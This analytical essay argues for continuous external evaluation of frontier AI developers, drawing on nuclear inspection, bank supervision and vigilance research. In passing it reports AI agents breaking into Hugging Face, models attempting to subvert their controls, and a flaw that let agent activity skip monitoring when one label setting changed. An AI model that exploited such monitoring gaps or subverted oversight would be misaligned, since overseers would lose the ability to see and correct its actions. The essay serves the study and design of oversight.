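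Throughout the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, inspected the material Iraq had declared and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, with some of the work done at Tuwaitha, a complex they had been visiting regularly. The agency's findings about the declared material had been correct, but Iraq's declaration was badly incomplete. The IAEA learned from this to treat correctness and completeness as separate questions. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activity in states that accept it.

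OpenAI's current agreements are of limited use for checking completeness, because Apollo Research may be able to check the agreed material very well but can't vouch for the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can also withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, though it has promised not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable.

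### The argument for continuous assessment

Charnock and colleagues, in a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, compare three lengths of embedded assessment. A fixed term lets both sides plan staff and costs, which makes a developer more willing to agree. But nobody knows how long the work will take until they understand the company's systems, and an evaluator who finds something strange in the last week has a reason not to investigate it. The Hugging Face investigation, which overran, involved roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The AI-assisted analysis alone cost about $400,000.

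A flexible assessment ends when evaluators have met agreed criteria, such as completing a set of tests or answering each question to a stated level of confidence. This gives them time to investigate a surprising result or rerun a broken test. But the cost is harder to predict, and the developer may think the evidence is sufficient before the evaluators do. After the evaluators leave, no outsider examines what changes until the next visit.

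Continuous assessment removes those gaps. The evaluators already know the systems and have their laptops and permissions, so they can start investigating an incident the same day. They can also follow a repair until it is finished and check later that it still works, which METR and Redwood Research had not done for OpenAI's patches. The drawbacks are that both sides must constantly provide staff and that evaluators may grow too close to the people they assess.

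Charnock and colleagues conclude that continuous assessment is probably already justified, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, they recommend periodic reviews of flexible length, plus extra reviews after serious incidents or major changes, but they don't consider these equivalent to continuous assessment. They accept that permanent access would be hard to justify where systems change slowly and periodic reviews provide comparable assurance, though they expect such cases to be uncommon.

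The recommendation for continuous assessment is based on the pace of change in AI, so it would still apply if perceived risk fell. If the public stopped worrying in 2029 while developers were still replacing their models every few months, findings would go out of date as quickly as they do now. The argument would weaken if development slowed sharply, even if people were still frightened.

### Assurance levels

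*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) made a broader proposal in January, two months before METR's first embedded assessment. Auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to judge their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole company, because a model that passes its tests can still be dangerous in a badly run company.

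Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the organisation. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. The second, which requires more confidential access and less reliance on the company's statements, is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, so no auditor can currently give a strong guarantee of completeness, however long the audit continues.

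Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is similarly cautious. It says that an independent evaluation can give a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, but that the science is too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe.

A finding can go out of date even if it was made at a high assurance level. An excellent audit from last year may be less useful than a superficial one from last week if the company rebuilt its monitoring in between. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. For example, a finding that agents can't reach the internet might hold only while the company uses the same sandbox software and network rules. If the company changed either, the finding would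 lapse until somebody checked again.

Brundage and colleagues would examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture periodically, review major changes when they happen, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. Charnock and colleagues would keep people at the developer throughout. They disagree more about how much of the checking can be automated than about how fast findings expire. Both papers conclude that one-off audits aren't enough, but they share four authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), drawing on public law, also argue for ongoing rather than episodic evaluation, and say that existing law on performance measurement and procurement already provides a mandate for it.

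### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research, which studies scheming, breaks the problem into claims that evidence could prove wrong. It set out this approach in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the next day, in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it named four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment of itself or its successors, or the controls on them. Each claim goes out of date for a different reason:

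| Claim | What would put a confirmed answer out of date |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A new training run, or new tasks in the current one |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Further training, new tools or a better testing method |
| Models never attempted subversion in internal use | Another day of use |
| Somebody would detect subversive reasoning | Training that changes how the model writes out its reasoning |

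Evaluators could settle the claim about training once for each run. They would need what Apollo Research calls a training-run assessment, which covers the run's tasks and rewards, intermediate versions of the model, and the developer's response to warning signs. If the developer keeps those records, a team could do the assessment some months later without losing much.

The claim about internal use needs constant attention, and a single subversion attempt anywhere would make it false. If models attempted subversion in one session in 100,000, an evaluator who read 1,000 sessions chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing an attempt. To have a 95% chance, the evaluator would need to cover about 300,000 sessions and would have to rely on software to search them. Under the November agreement, Apollo could at best confirm that it found no attempt in the periods OpenAI let it examine.

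When the work is divided into claims, readers can see which ones the evaluators failed to assess. Evaluators who write "we could not assess the third claim" tell readers more than those who write only that they had no major concerns. Apollo plans two reports on OpenAI that will list the questions it couldn't assess. But evaluators who test a fixed list of claims may overlook a danger that isn't on it, and talking with staff is one of the better ways to hear of such dangers. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, under which it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule keeps gossip out of public reports, but it may also exclude a true account that only one engineer can give.

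Apollo Research has an interest in recommending persistent access because it wants to do this work. In January it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which can make a profit but has a stated public purpose. The expiry conditions in the table don't depend on Apollo's interest, and they suggest that only some of the four claims need evaluators present all the time.

### Delay between visits

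Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every four months. It would grow eightfold (2³) between yearly visits and about 1.7-fold (2^0.75) between quarterly visits. On a random day, the latest finding would be half an interval old on average, which is six months with yearly visits and six weeks with quarterly visits. The measure would have grown 2.8-fold after six months and by 30% after six weeks.

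If a capability measure rises eightfold in a year, a yearly evaluator returns to a very different system. Some earlier findings will still hold, and the rise doesn't imply an eightfold rise in danger. To keep growth between visits below 25% at that rate, evaluators would have to come about every five or six weeks. If the measure took two years to double, they could come every seven or eight months.

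The IAEA similarly sets its timeliness goals roughly according to how long a state would need to turn a type of nuclear material into a weapon. The goal is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that hasn't been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

The other important quantity is how long a breach can continue before an evaluator catches it. Suppose visits are T months apart, a breach begins at a random moment and continues, and each visit catches it with probability p. The next visit is T/2 months away on average. Evaluators need 1/p visits on average to catch the breach, and each visit after the first adds T months. The expected delay is therefore T/2 + T(1/p − 1), or T(1/p − 1/2):

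| Chance that a visit catches the breach | Delay with yearly visits | Delay with quarterly visits | Delay with monthly visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 25% | 42 months | 10.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 10% | 114 months | 28.5 months | 9.5 months |

If each visit has a 50% chance of catching a breach, replacing yearly visits with quarterly ones reduces the expected delay in detection from 18 months to 4.5. But this assumes that a quarterly visit is as thorough as a yearly one, which means four times as much work. If evaluators instead have only twelve weeks a year, enough for a 50% chance of catching a breach in a single visit, each of four three-week visits would have only about a 16% chance. The expected delay would then be 17.4 months, barely shorter than with one yearly visit.

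Set-up time makes short visits even worse. If evaluators lose the first week of each visit to getting access and learning what has changed, the expected delay is about 19.5 months with one long visit and 26 months with four short ones, so frequent visits are not automatically better than rare ones. A resident team that spread the same twelve weeks of work evenly over the year, without repeating the set-up, would take about 17 months. Avoiding repeated set-up is therefore one of the better arguments Charnock and colleagues make for continuous assessment.

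The formula also assumes that each visit has an independent chance of finding a breach. Evaluators who never have access to the relevant system will miss a breach there every time. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, a higher p would have helped the inspectors much more than a smaller T.

A short breach can begin and end between visits. If a developer drops a safeguard for two months to meet a launch date and then restores it, a brief yearly visit has a one-in-six chance of falling in that period, and quarterly visits have a two-in-three chance. With p at 50%, evaluators would catch about 8% of such breaches with yearly visits and 33% with quarterly visits. They could catch many more if the company kept records that they could read afterwards.

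### An unbroken record

Nuclear inspectors call such a record continuity of knowledge. After measuring a container of uranium, they can attach a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, and point a camera at the storeroom. If the seal is intact and the footage uninterrupted at the next visit, they can vouch for the contents without measuring everything again. If the seal is broken or the footage has a gap, they can no longer assume the contents are the same.

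Sometimes inspectors can repair the damage by measuring the material again, as with a sealed container whose original contents they know. This doesn't work well for a factory that has been making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because inspectors can count the centrifuges still there but can't tell how many the factory made and sent elsewhere.

After a gap in oversight, claims about an AI developer's models could be easy to check, while claims about conduct or completeness could be impossible to check. Evaluators can test a model a year later if the company has kept it. But if nobody recorded what agents did during the gap, which permissions they had or how much computing power went into each training run, even a very good team may be unable to find out.

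### What inspectors lost in Iran

Under the nuclear deal that Iran signed with six world powers in 2015, IAEA inspectors could monitor its centrifuge workshops as well as its enrichment plants. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped allowing the extra monitoring, although inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants. Under a temporary arrangement, the agency's cameras kept running at the other sites, but Iran held the recordings and would hand them over only if it got relief from sanctions.

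This arrangement preserved continuity of knowledge only if the recordings survived and inspectors eventually saw them. In June 2021 an attack that Iran blamed on Israel damaged cameras at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj. Iran removed the cameras, and the IAEA couldn't recover the recording from one of them. In June 2022, after the agency's board criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 more. The agency later said it had lost, and could not restore, continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, certain centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

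Inspectors could no longer tell whether Iran had hidden any centrifuges, so foreign governments had to guess how quickly it could enrich uranium at a secret site. The agency still had good information about Iran's enriched uranium because its inspectors continued to measure it.

It lost that too in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the attacks began. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's usual measure. Iran suspended cooperation in July. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but not to the bombed enrichment plants. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the stockpile for five months, although it normally checks such material every month, and that it had lost continuity of knowledge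 of the material at the bombed sites.

Iran would deny that inspection had protected it. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, Israel attacked the next day, and Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack. A government or company that hosts inspectors risks giving its opponents evidence to use against it. Refusing inspectors carries a different risk, as Iraq's history shows.

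### Iraq after December 1998

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and sent inspectors to check. Iraq obstructed them for years, hid documents, and in 1991 secretly destroyed many weapons without keeping proper records. By 1998 the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still produce a meaningful amount of material for a nuclear weapon, but important questions about chemical and biological weapons remained open. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq didn't let the weapons inspectors back for almost four years.

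During that time the IAEA told the Security Council that it could no longer give any assurance that Iraq was complying with the Council's demands. American intelligence agencies had depended heavily on the inspectors. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the agencies had no human sources of their own in Iraq collecting information on these weapons after 1998. Analysts relied instead on old assumptions and unreliable informants, and in October 2002 the agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

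The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had abandoned its biological weapons programme in the mid-1990s. Iraq did break the limits on missile range, and the group believed that Saddam Hussein wanted to restart some programmes once sanctions ended. But for most of the period when foreign governments feared that Iraq had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, it didn't have them and couldn't prove that it didn't.

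Hans Blix, who led the UN weapons inspectors when they returned to Iraq in November 2002, told the Security Council about an Iraqi air force document suggesting that Iraq had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and Blix said he had to assume the agent was unaccounted for. Iraq may have used or destroyed the bombs long before, but showing that would have required records from the time.

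Verification can therefore protect the developer being inspected. If a false rumour of a secret training run spread, the developer could ask evaluators it had kept through a quiet period to confirm what its computers had been doing. If it had sent them away in 2027, it could still open its offices in 2029, but its critics might reasonably ask about the two years in between.

The gap in inspections was at most one of several causes of the 2003 war. American law had supported removing Saddam since October 1998, before the inspectors left, and the attacks of September 2001 made the Bush administration much less willing to tolerate possible threats. Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Inspectors were back in Iraq for almost four months before the invasion. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and Blix said the remaining disarmament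 tasks would take months, not years, but the United States and its allies still invaded. If inspectors had stayed after 1998, the weapons claims would have been harder to believe, but nobody can show that this would have prevented the war.

### Whether logs or periodic audits would do as well

A sceptic could accept all this and still see no need for resident evaluators. Nuclear inspectors rely on cameras and seals between visits. AI work already happens on computers, so a developer could send outside evaluators a tamper-evident log of what its agents do, and an auditor could check the equipment once a year. Software can read far more of a log than six residents can. Remote evaluators are also less likely to overhear trade secrets or become friendly with the staff, and one team could cover several companies, which matters because few organisations are qualified to do the work.

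It is hard to know whether the log is complete. During the March pilot, METR found that Anthropic monitored certain agent activity only if the software labelled it as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Changing one setting removed the label, so the activity bypassed the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues quote METR's judgement that this flaw was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider with only the monitoring records could have read every line without noticing that activity was missing.

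A developer could instead build a copy of its internal systems for remote evaluators to test. But evaluators would have trouble confirming that the copy was accurate, and the developer would have to update it every time the real system changed. Remote access to sensitive systems is also a security risk, because an attacker who steals an evaluator's credentials might use them to copy a model. Evaluators who work on company premises can use company devices that never leave the building, as METR and Redwood's researchers did at OpenAI.

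Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. But the sceptic is proposing continuous logs, which this argument does not address.

These examples are good evidence for access to a company's internal systems, but weaker evidence for permanent access. One METR employee found the labelling flaw during a three-week visit, and the later test at OpenAI also took three weeks, so short visits have arguably worked well so far. Nobody has yet compared a resident team with repeated visits at an AI company, and the main arguments for permanent access are still the speed of change and the effort of starting again.

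Periodic audits would probably be enough for checking a completed training run or a company's governance, if the developer kept full records. They are much less suitable for checking daily conduct. Reviews triggered by major changes could partly make up for this, but many of those changes are visible only inside the company, so evaluators would depend on the developer to report them.

Automatic logs and human evaluators work better together. Logs can cover every night and weekend, and evaluators who know the company can check that no activity bypasses them. As better software takes over reading the logs, a smaller team might be enough. Relying on logs alone is risky because the developer could withhold them. The monitoring cameras at Iran's nuclear sites kept recording for more than a year while Iran decided whether anyone outside would see the footage.

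## Keeping oversight working without a clear adversary

Evaluators with permanent desks and complete logs can still do their work badly, and they are more likely to when they have nobody in particular to catch. An adversary gives inspectors something definite to look for and funders a reason to keep paying. Staff read more carefully because they expect to find something, and the public puts up with the cost and intrusion. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 gave AI evaluators all of these advantages. If nothing similar happens for three years, evaluators will have to work without them.

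### Who the adversary might be

AI has several possible adversaries, and some of the danger involves none at all:

| Source of harm | What evaluators would look for | Who might be hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer cutting corners | Safeguards that exist on paper but not in practice | Managers |
| A misaligned model | Attempts to get round monitoring, or reasoning about how to | The model |
| An outside attacker | Stolen credentials, copied model files | The attacker |
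| Error | Wrong settings, assumptions nobody has tested | Nobody |

Error is probably the most common source of problems. For example, METR found a labelling flaw in Anthropic's monitoring that let some agent activity go unrecorded. Nobody had hidden the flaw, and the company seems not to have known about it.

Engineers will be less open with an evaluator who treats the developer as the enemy, so that evaluator will be worse at finding errors. But a dishonest manager can more easily fool an evaluator who assumes good faith. Some methods avoid this choice, such as reading a random sample of agents' logs, which can turn up any of the four without accusing anyone.

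### Paying overseers who catch nobody

In an inspection game, an inspector who never finds a breach loses the incentive to inspect. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked whether paying overseers differently could prevent this. In their model, a government requires AI companies to use private regulators. Each regulator first chooses to be good, which costs it 1 unit and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, or poor, which costs nothing and catches nobody. Companies see which kind they have before deciding how to behave. Some companies are always safe, some are never safe, and some are safe only under a good regulator.

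Bova and colleagues focus mainly on what they call the dilemma zone, where society would prefer companies to be safe but each company gains by skipping precautions. In their main example, skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60% risk of disaster. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for catching unsafe companies. When a good regulator arrives, the companies that respond to regulators become safe. The regulator then has nobody to catch, so it earns no bounty and loses the 1 it spends on being good. It lowers its quality to save the money, and the responsive companies notice and become unsafe again. The market stays in this state because a regulator that improved could expect at most 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 in bounties, which is less than the cost of 1. A bounty above 1.67 would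 cover the cost if companies stayed unsafe, but the responsive ones would become safe as soon as the regulator improved, and the bounties would disappear.

The alternative that Bova and colleagues recommend is "vigilant" pay. Every regulator gets 1.2, and the government takes the money back if an unsafe company slips past. Companies in the model compete in pairs, so when both are unsafe a regulator keeps its payment only by catching both, which a good one does 36% of the time. The regulators' earnings are then:

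| Pay | How companies behave | Good regulator | Poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 |
| Bounty | Never safe | −0.28 | 0 |
| Vigilant | Safe only under a good regulator | 0.2 | 0 |
| Vigilant | Never safe | −0.57 | 0 |
| Vigilant | Always safe | 0.2 | 1.2 |

With vigilant pay, a regulator facing responsive companies does better by being good even though it never catches anyone, because the government pays for the deterrent whether or not any company is currently misbehaving. In the simulations, many regulators in the dilemma zone stay good under vigilant pay, while practically none do under bounty pay.

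The bottom row shows what happens if companies drift into being safe whatever the regulator does, as they might in a calm period. A poor regulator then earns 1 more than a good one, because there is no unsafe behaviour to miss. Bova and colleagues find that regulators sometimes become complacent under these conditions, and that unsafe behaviour can then return. Vigilant pay makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

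A bigger weakness is that the model assumes the government discovers every miss. If it discovers only a fraction q of them, a poor regulator facing responsive companies keeps 1.2 × (1 − q) on average, and being good pays better only if q is above 1/1.2, or 83%. That would be hard for a government that hired private regulators partly because it lacked the expertise to check the companies itself. Doubling the payment to 2.4 would lower the figure to 42%, but Bova and colleagues also find that generous payments keep strict regulators at work where the risk is low and society would prefer companies to move faster. They accept that their scheme needs a government able to monitor AI companies independently, but in a quiet period the government's monitors would also have nobody to catch.

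The model's numbers aren't forecasts, because it simulates 50 regulators and 50 companies that copy whoever is doing well. Frontier AI has only a handful of each, and their managers presumably think further ahead. But the reasoning about bounties seems sound without the numbers, and it also applies to people who have never been offered a bounty. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can work as a hidden bounty if regulators win trust, and later contracts, by exposing unsafe behaviour. AI evaluators are in a similar position. One that finds an alarming vulnerability gets press coverage and probably donations, while one that spends a year at a careful company has little to show for it. A funder could counter this by committing money for several years and judging evaluators on whether anyone later finds an important problem they could have caught.

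### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

Even a well-paid, conscientious evaluator has trouble finding rare things. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

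Experience doesn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies finding it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and calls it "particularly stubborn". Real screening is also harder than the laboratory version. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, North American breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. The effect occurs partly because people who rarely see a target become less willing to report one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* adds that they decide more quickly that a bag is clear and look at fewer of the objects in it.

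These percentages may not carry over to someone reading an agent's logs, which is slower and takes more thought than glancing at an X-ray. Software will also do most of the reading, and it doesn't get bored, but whoever checks its alerts will face the same problem. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 sessions, ten of which contain misconduct, and flags nine of those ten along with 1% of the harmless sessions. The person checking gets about 1,009 alerts, of which nine, or 0.9%, are real. That is close to the rate at which Wolfe's searchers missed 30%. At that miss rate, the person would find about six of the ten sessions with misconduct.

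The obvious remedy is to plant fake incidents so that evaluators see incidents more often. If one log in 1,000 contained a real incident, raising the rate to 5% would take about 52 added logs with fake incidents, or roughly 5% more reading. Raising it to 50% would take almost 1,000 and double the reading. A 5% rate may still be too low, since *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% or fewer of searches.

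According to the same article, Wolfe and other researchers tried seven remedies, including slowing searchers down and having them work in pairs. Only one improved the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. The experimenters occasionally gave searchers a burst of images in which targets were common, told them how they had done, and then returned them to the ordinary images. An AI evaluator could copy this by starting the day with 40 logs, half of them containing planted misconduct, and finding out what they had missed before moving on to the real logs.

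Planting known cases has had mixed results elsewhere. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding them to a set of mammograms was no better than having two people screen each one. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paying more for the rare target improved its detection, but how often the target appeared had a stronger effect. Paying for vigilance would therefore improve attention somewhat at best.

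Planted incidents also show whether an evaluator is missing things, which may be their more important use. A funder that planted 20 in a year could expect an evaluator with a 60% detection rate to catch about 12, and one who had stopped looking to catch none. Pay for vigilance could then depend on the result, without waiting for an accident. But the developer has to help place the fakes without tipping off the evaluators, and someone must keep a secret list so that nobody mistakes a fake for a real escape. The fakes will also resemble failures that people have already imagined, so a good score is weak evidence that an evaluator would catch other kinds.

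### Growing close

Evaluators who spend three years around the same engineers will come to like some of them, and may start to see the company's problems as the company does, even if nobody offers a bribe. Regulators call this capture. Bova and colleagues point out that the people qualified to regulate AI tend to come from the industry and share its contacts, which can lead to groupthink about what the risks are. They add that captured oversight may be worse than none, because it discourages others from stepping in.

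Factory audits provide some evidence of capture. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by the management scholars Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, analysed thousands of audits of factories that supply large brands. It found that auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the same factory before, and when the factory was paying for the audit. The first finding is what capture would produce, though some of those factories may simply have improved after the earlier visit.

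The usual remedy is to rotate staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long limited its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant, and American banking regulators generally move the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years. Senior bank examiners must also wait a year after leaving the government before they can work for a bank they examined.

These limits may be far too long. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. One interviewee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. If that is typical, a five-year limit would do very little to prevent capture.

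Shorter limits waste evaluators' knowledge of the company, which is the main reason for placing them inside it. If an evaluator needs six months to learn a developer's systems, they spend a quarter of a two-year posting learning, but only a tenth of a five-year one. Staggering the moves would help. A team of six could replace two people every year, so that everyone stayed for three years and four of the six always knew the systems. The shortage of evaluators is a harder problem. Someone leaving Anthropic can hardly rotate to OpenAI if the companies bar evaluators from working at a competitor.

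Bringing in outside reviewers for short periods might work better than rotating the residents. A reviewer from another organisation could spend a week each quarter reading the team's raw notes and asking why it had dismissed certain things. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, a newcomer would probably have asked about the clogged filters. Bova and colleagues similarly suggest that a company would find it harder to win over many regulators with overlapping duties than one, though they don't model this.

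### Seeing threats that are not there

Overseers can also err in the opposite direction by exaggerating, partly out of self-interest. Bova and colleagues note that a regulator paid by bounty has a reason to fake or inflate its findings, particularly when companies are behaving well and there is nothing real to report. Around 1960, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The highest estimates came from the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful.

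People also exaggerate without meaning to. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), the psychologist David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, participants started calling purple dots blue, even when the experimenters had warned them and paid them to be consistent. Participants also saw more neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and rejected more harmless research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

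This seems to conflict with Wolfe's finding that people overlook rare targets. The difference may partly depend on whether people find out when they are wrong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of this factor. The two effects may also apply to different parts of an evaluator's job. An agent either copied a file to an outside server or it didn't, and an evaluator who hasn't seen this happen for a year could easily overlook it. "Deceptive" is much vaguer, and after a year without a blatant lie, an evaluator might start applying the word to a model that had merely left something out.

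A team could check itself for this kind of drift. Suppose that in 2026 it judges 15 of 50 transcripts to be deceptive. In 2029 it mixes the same 50, unlabelled, into its ordinary work. If it now judges 30 of them to be deceptive, it is applying a broader standard, and that change accounts for at least some of the rise in reported deception since 2026.

Mandates can also expand. President Roosevelt founded the charity now called the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. When vaccines had nearly eliminated the disease in the United States, the charity turned to birth defects. Few people would object, and any donor who did could stop giving. A company that has to admit evaluators by law can't opt out. If it agreed to a search for agents that escape control, and the evaluators later move on to copyright and political bias, it can fairly complain that it never agreed to that. Those may be good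 subjects for oversight, but whoever wrote the mandate should decide whether to add them, not the evaluators alone.

### Findings that nobody acts on

Overseers who are afraid of exaggerating may withhold what they know. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, failed in March 2023 without a villain. It had bought long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

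The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, had 31 open supervisory findings against it when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers had, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Seven weeks later, a review led by Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, concluded that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities and hadn't done enough about those they did identify (Federal Reserve, 2023).

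People still disagree about why. Barr's review put part of the blame on policy. KQED reported that it criticised 2019 rule changes that had spared all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny, and a cultural shift towards less assertive policing. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's view that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, from bankregblog, called the review's conclusions about culture its most interesting and most nebulous. American Action Forum's *A mea culpa from the Fed* disputed that deregulation was to blame and pointed to inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises.

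Within two months, Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, complained that one board member had produced the report and that the others had not reviewed it before publication, according to Central Banking's *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report*. She later took over Barr's post and hired a consulting firm, Starling, to re-examine the failure. She announced its first findings in September 2026. Starling found that staff knew or should have known about the main vulnerabilities by March 2022, a year before the failure, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). It attributed the delay partly to a long-standing "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and partly to confusion over who could decide. Bowman said that neither the 2018 regulatory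 changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, had caused the delay. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history".

Both sides have an interest in where the blame falls. Barr had been in charge of supervision for about eight months when the bank failed, so blaming earlier policy suited him. Bowman had voted for the looser rules, as senators reminded her in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The senators also described Starling as "deeply connected" to Quarles. The Fed had not released Starling's full report when Bowman announced the findings. Campbell (2026) reports in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the preliminary version mainly assesses three earlier government reviews, so it gives outsiders little new evidence.

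The two explanations are compatible, since a timid staff may well become more timid under leaders who want lighter supervision. Someone with access to the Fed's files could test them by comparing how long supervisors took to act on findings at similar banks before and after 2018. The delays should be about the same if the timidity was long-standing, and longer after 2018 if policy was responsible.

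The points on which the reviews agree are more useful for AI. Supervisors had found serious weaknesses but acted too late. A supervisor who steps in whenever a problem has a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster will look wrong nine times out of ten, and the bank will complain every time. Colleagues who wait will usually seem wise, especially in good years. Paying overseers for what they detect doesn't solve this. The bank's supervisors had detected so much that they would have qualified for a good part of any such payment, despite acting too late.

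The Fed's remedy is a monthly report that takes unresolved concerns directly to senior officials. That deals with the confusion over authority, but a senior official may be just as reluctant to act. Agreeing on the consequence in advance would be better. Under such an agreement, for example, if a developer hadn't fixed a serious monitoring flaw within 60 days, the agents concerned would lose internet access unless a named executive signed an exception. The executive would then have to take responsibility for doing nothing, whereas at present evaluators have to justify every demand for action.

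### After the enemy has gone

Political support for oversight can fade even if overseers stay alert and honest. Alliances face the same difficulty when they win. *Is There Life After Victory?*, a National Interest article written a few years after the Cold War, argues that a great threat is what holds a coalition together. The alliance against Imperial Germany had ended by 1920, and the partnership between the United States and the Soviet Union outlasted the Second World War by only a few months. Several leading scholars expected NATO to break up too once the Soviet Union had collapsed.

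NATO outlasted the Cold War, and Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, tried to explain why. The standard answer was that institutions cost more to create than to maintain. Wallander objected that this can't fully explain NATO's survival, since the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's own alliance, had also been expensive to create, yet it dissolved. She argued that an institution's survival depends on what its rules and procedures can be used for. General assets, such as a way of sharing information and reaching decisions, are useful for many problems. Specific assets are useful for only one, much as a naval base is useful in one place while an aircraft carrier can go elsewhere.

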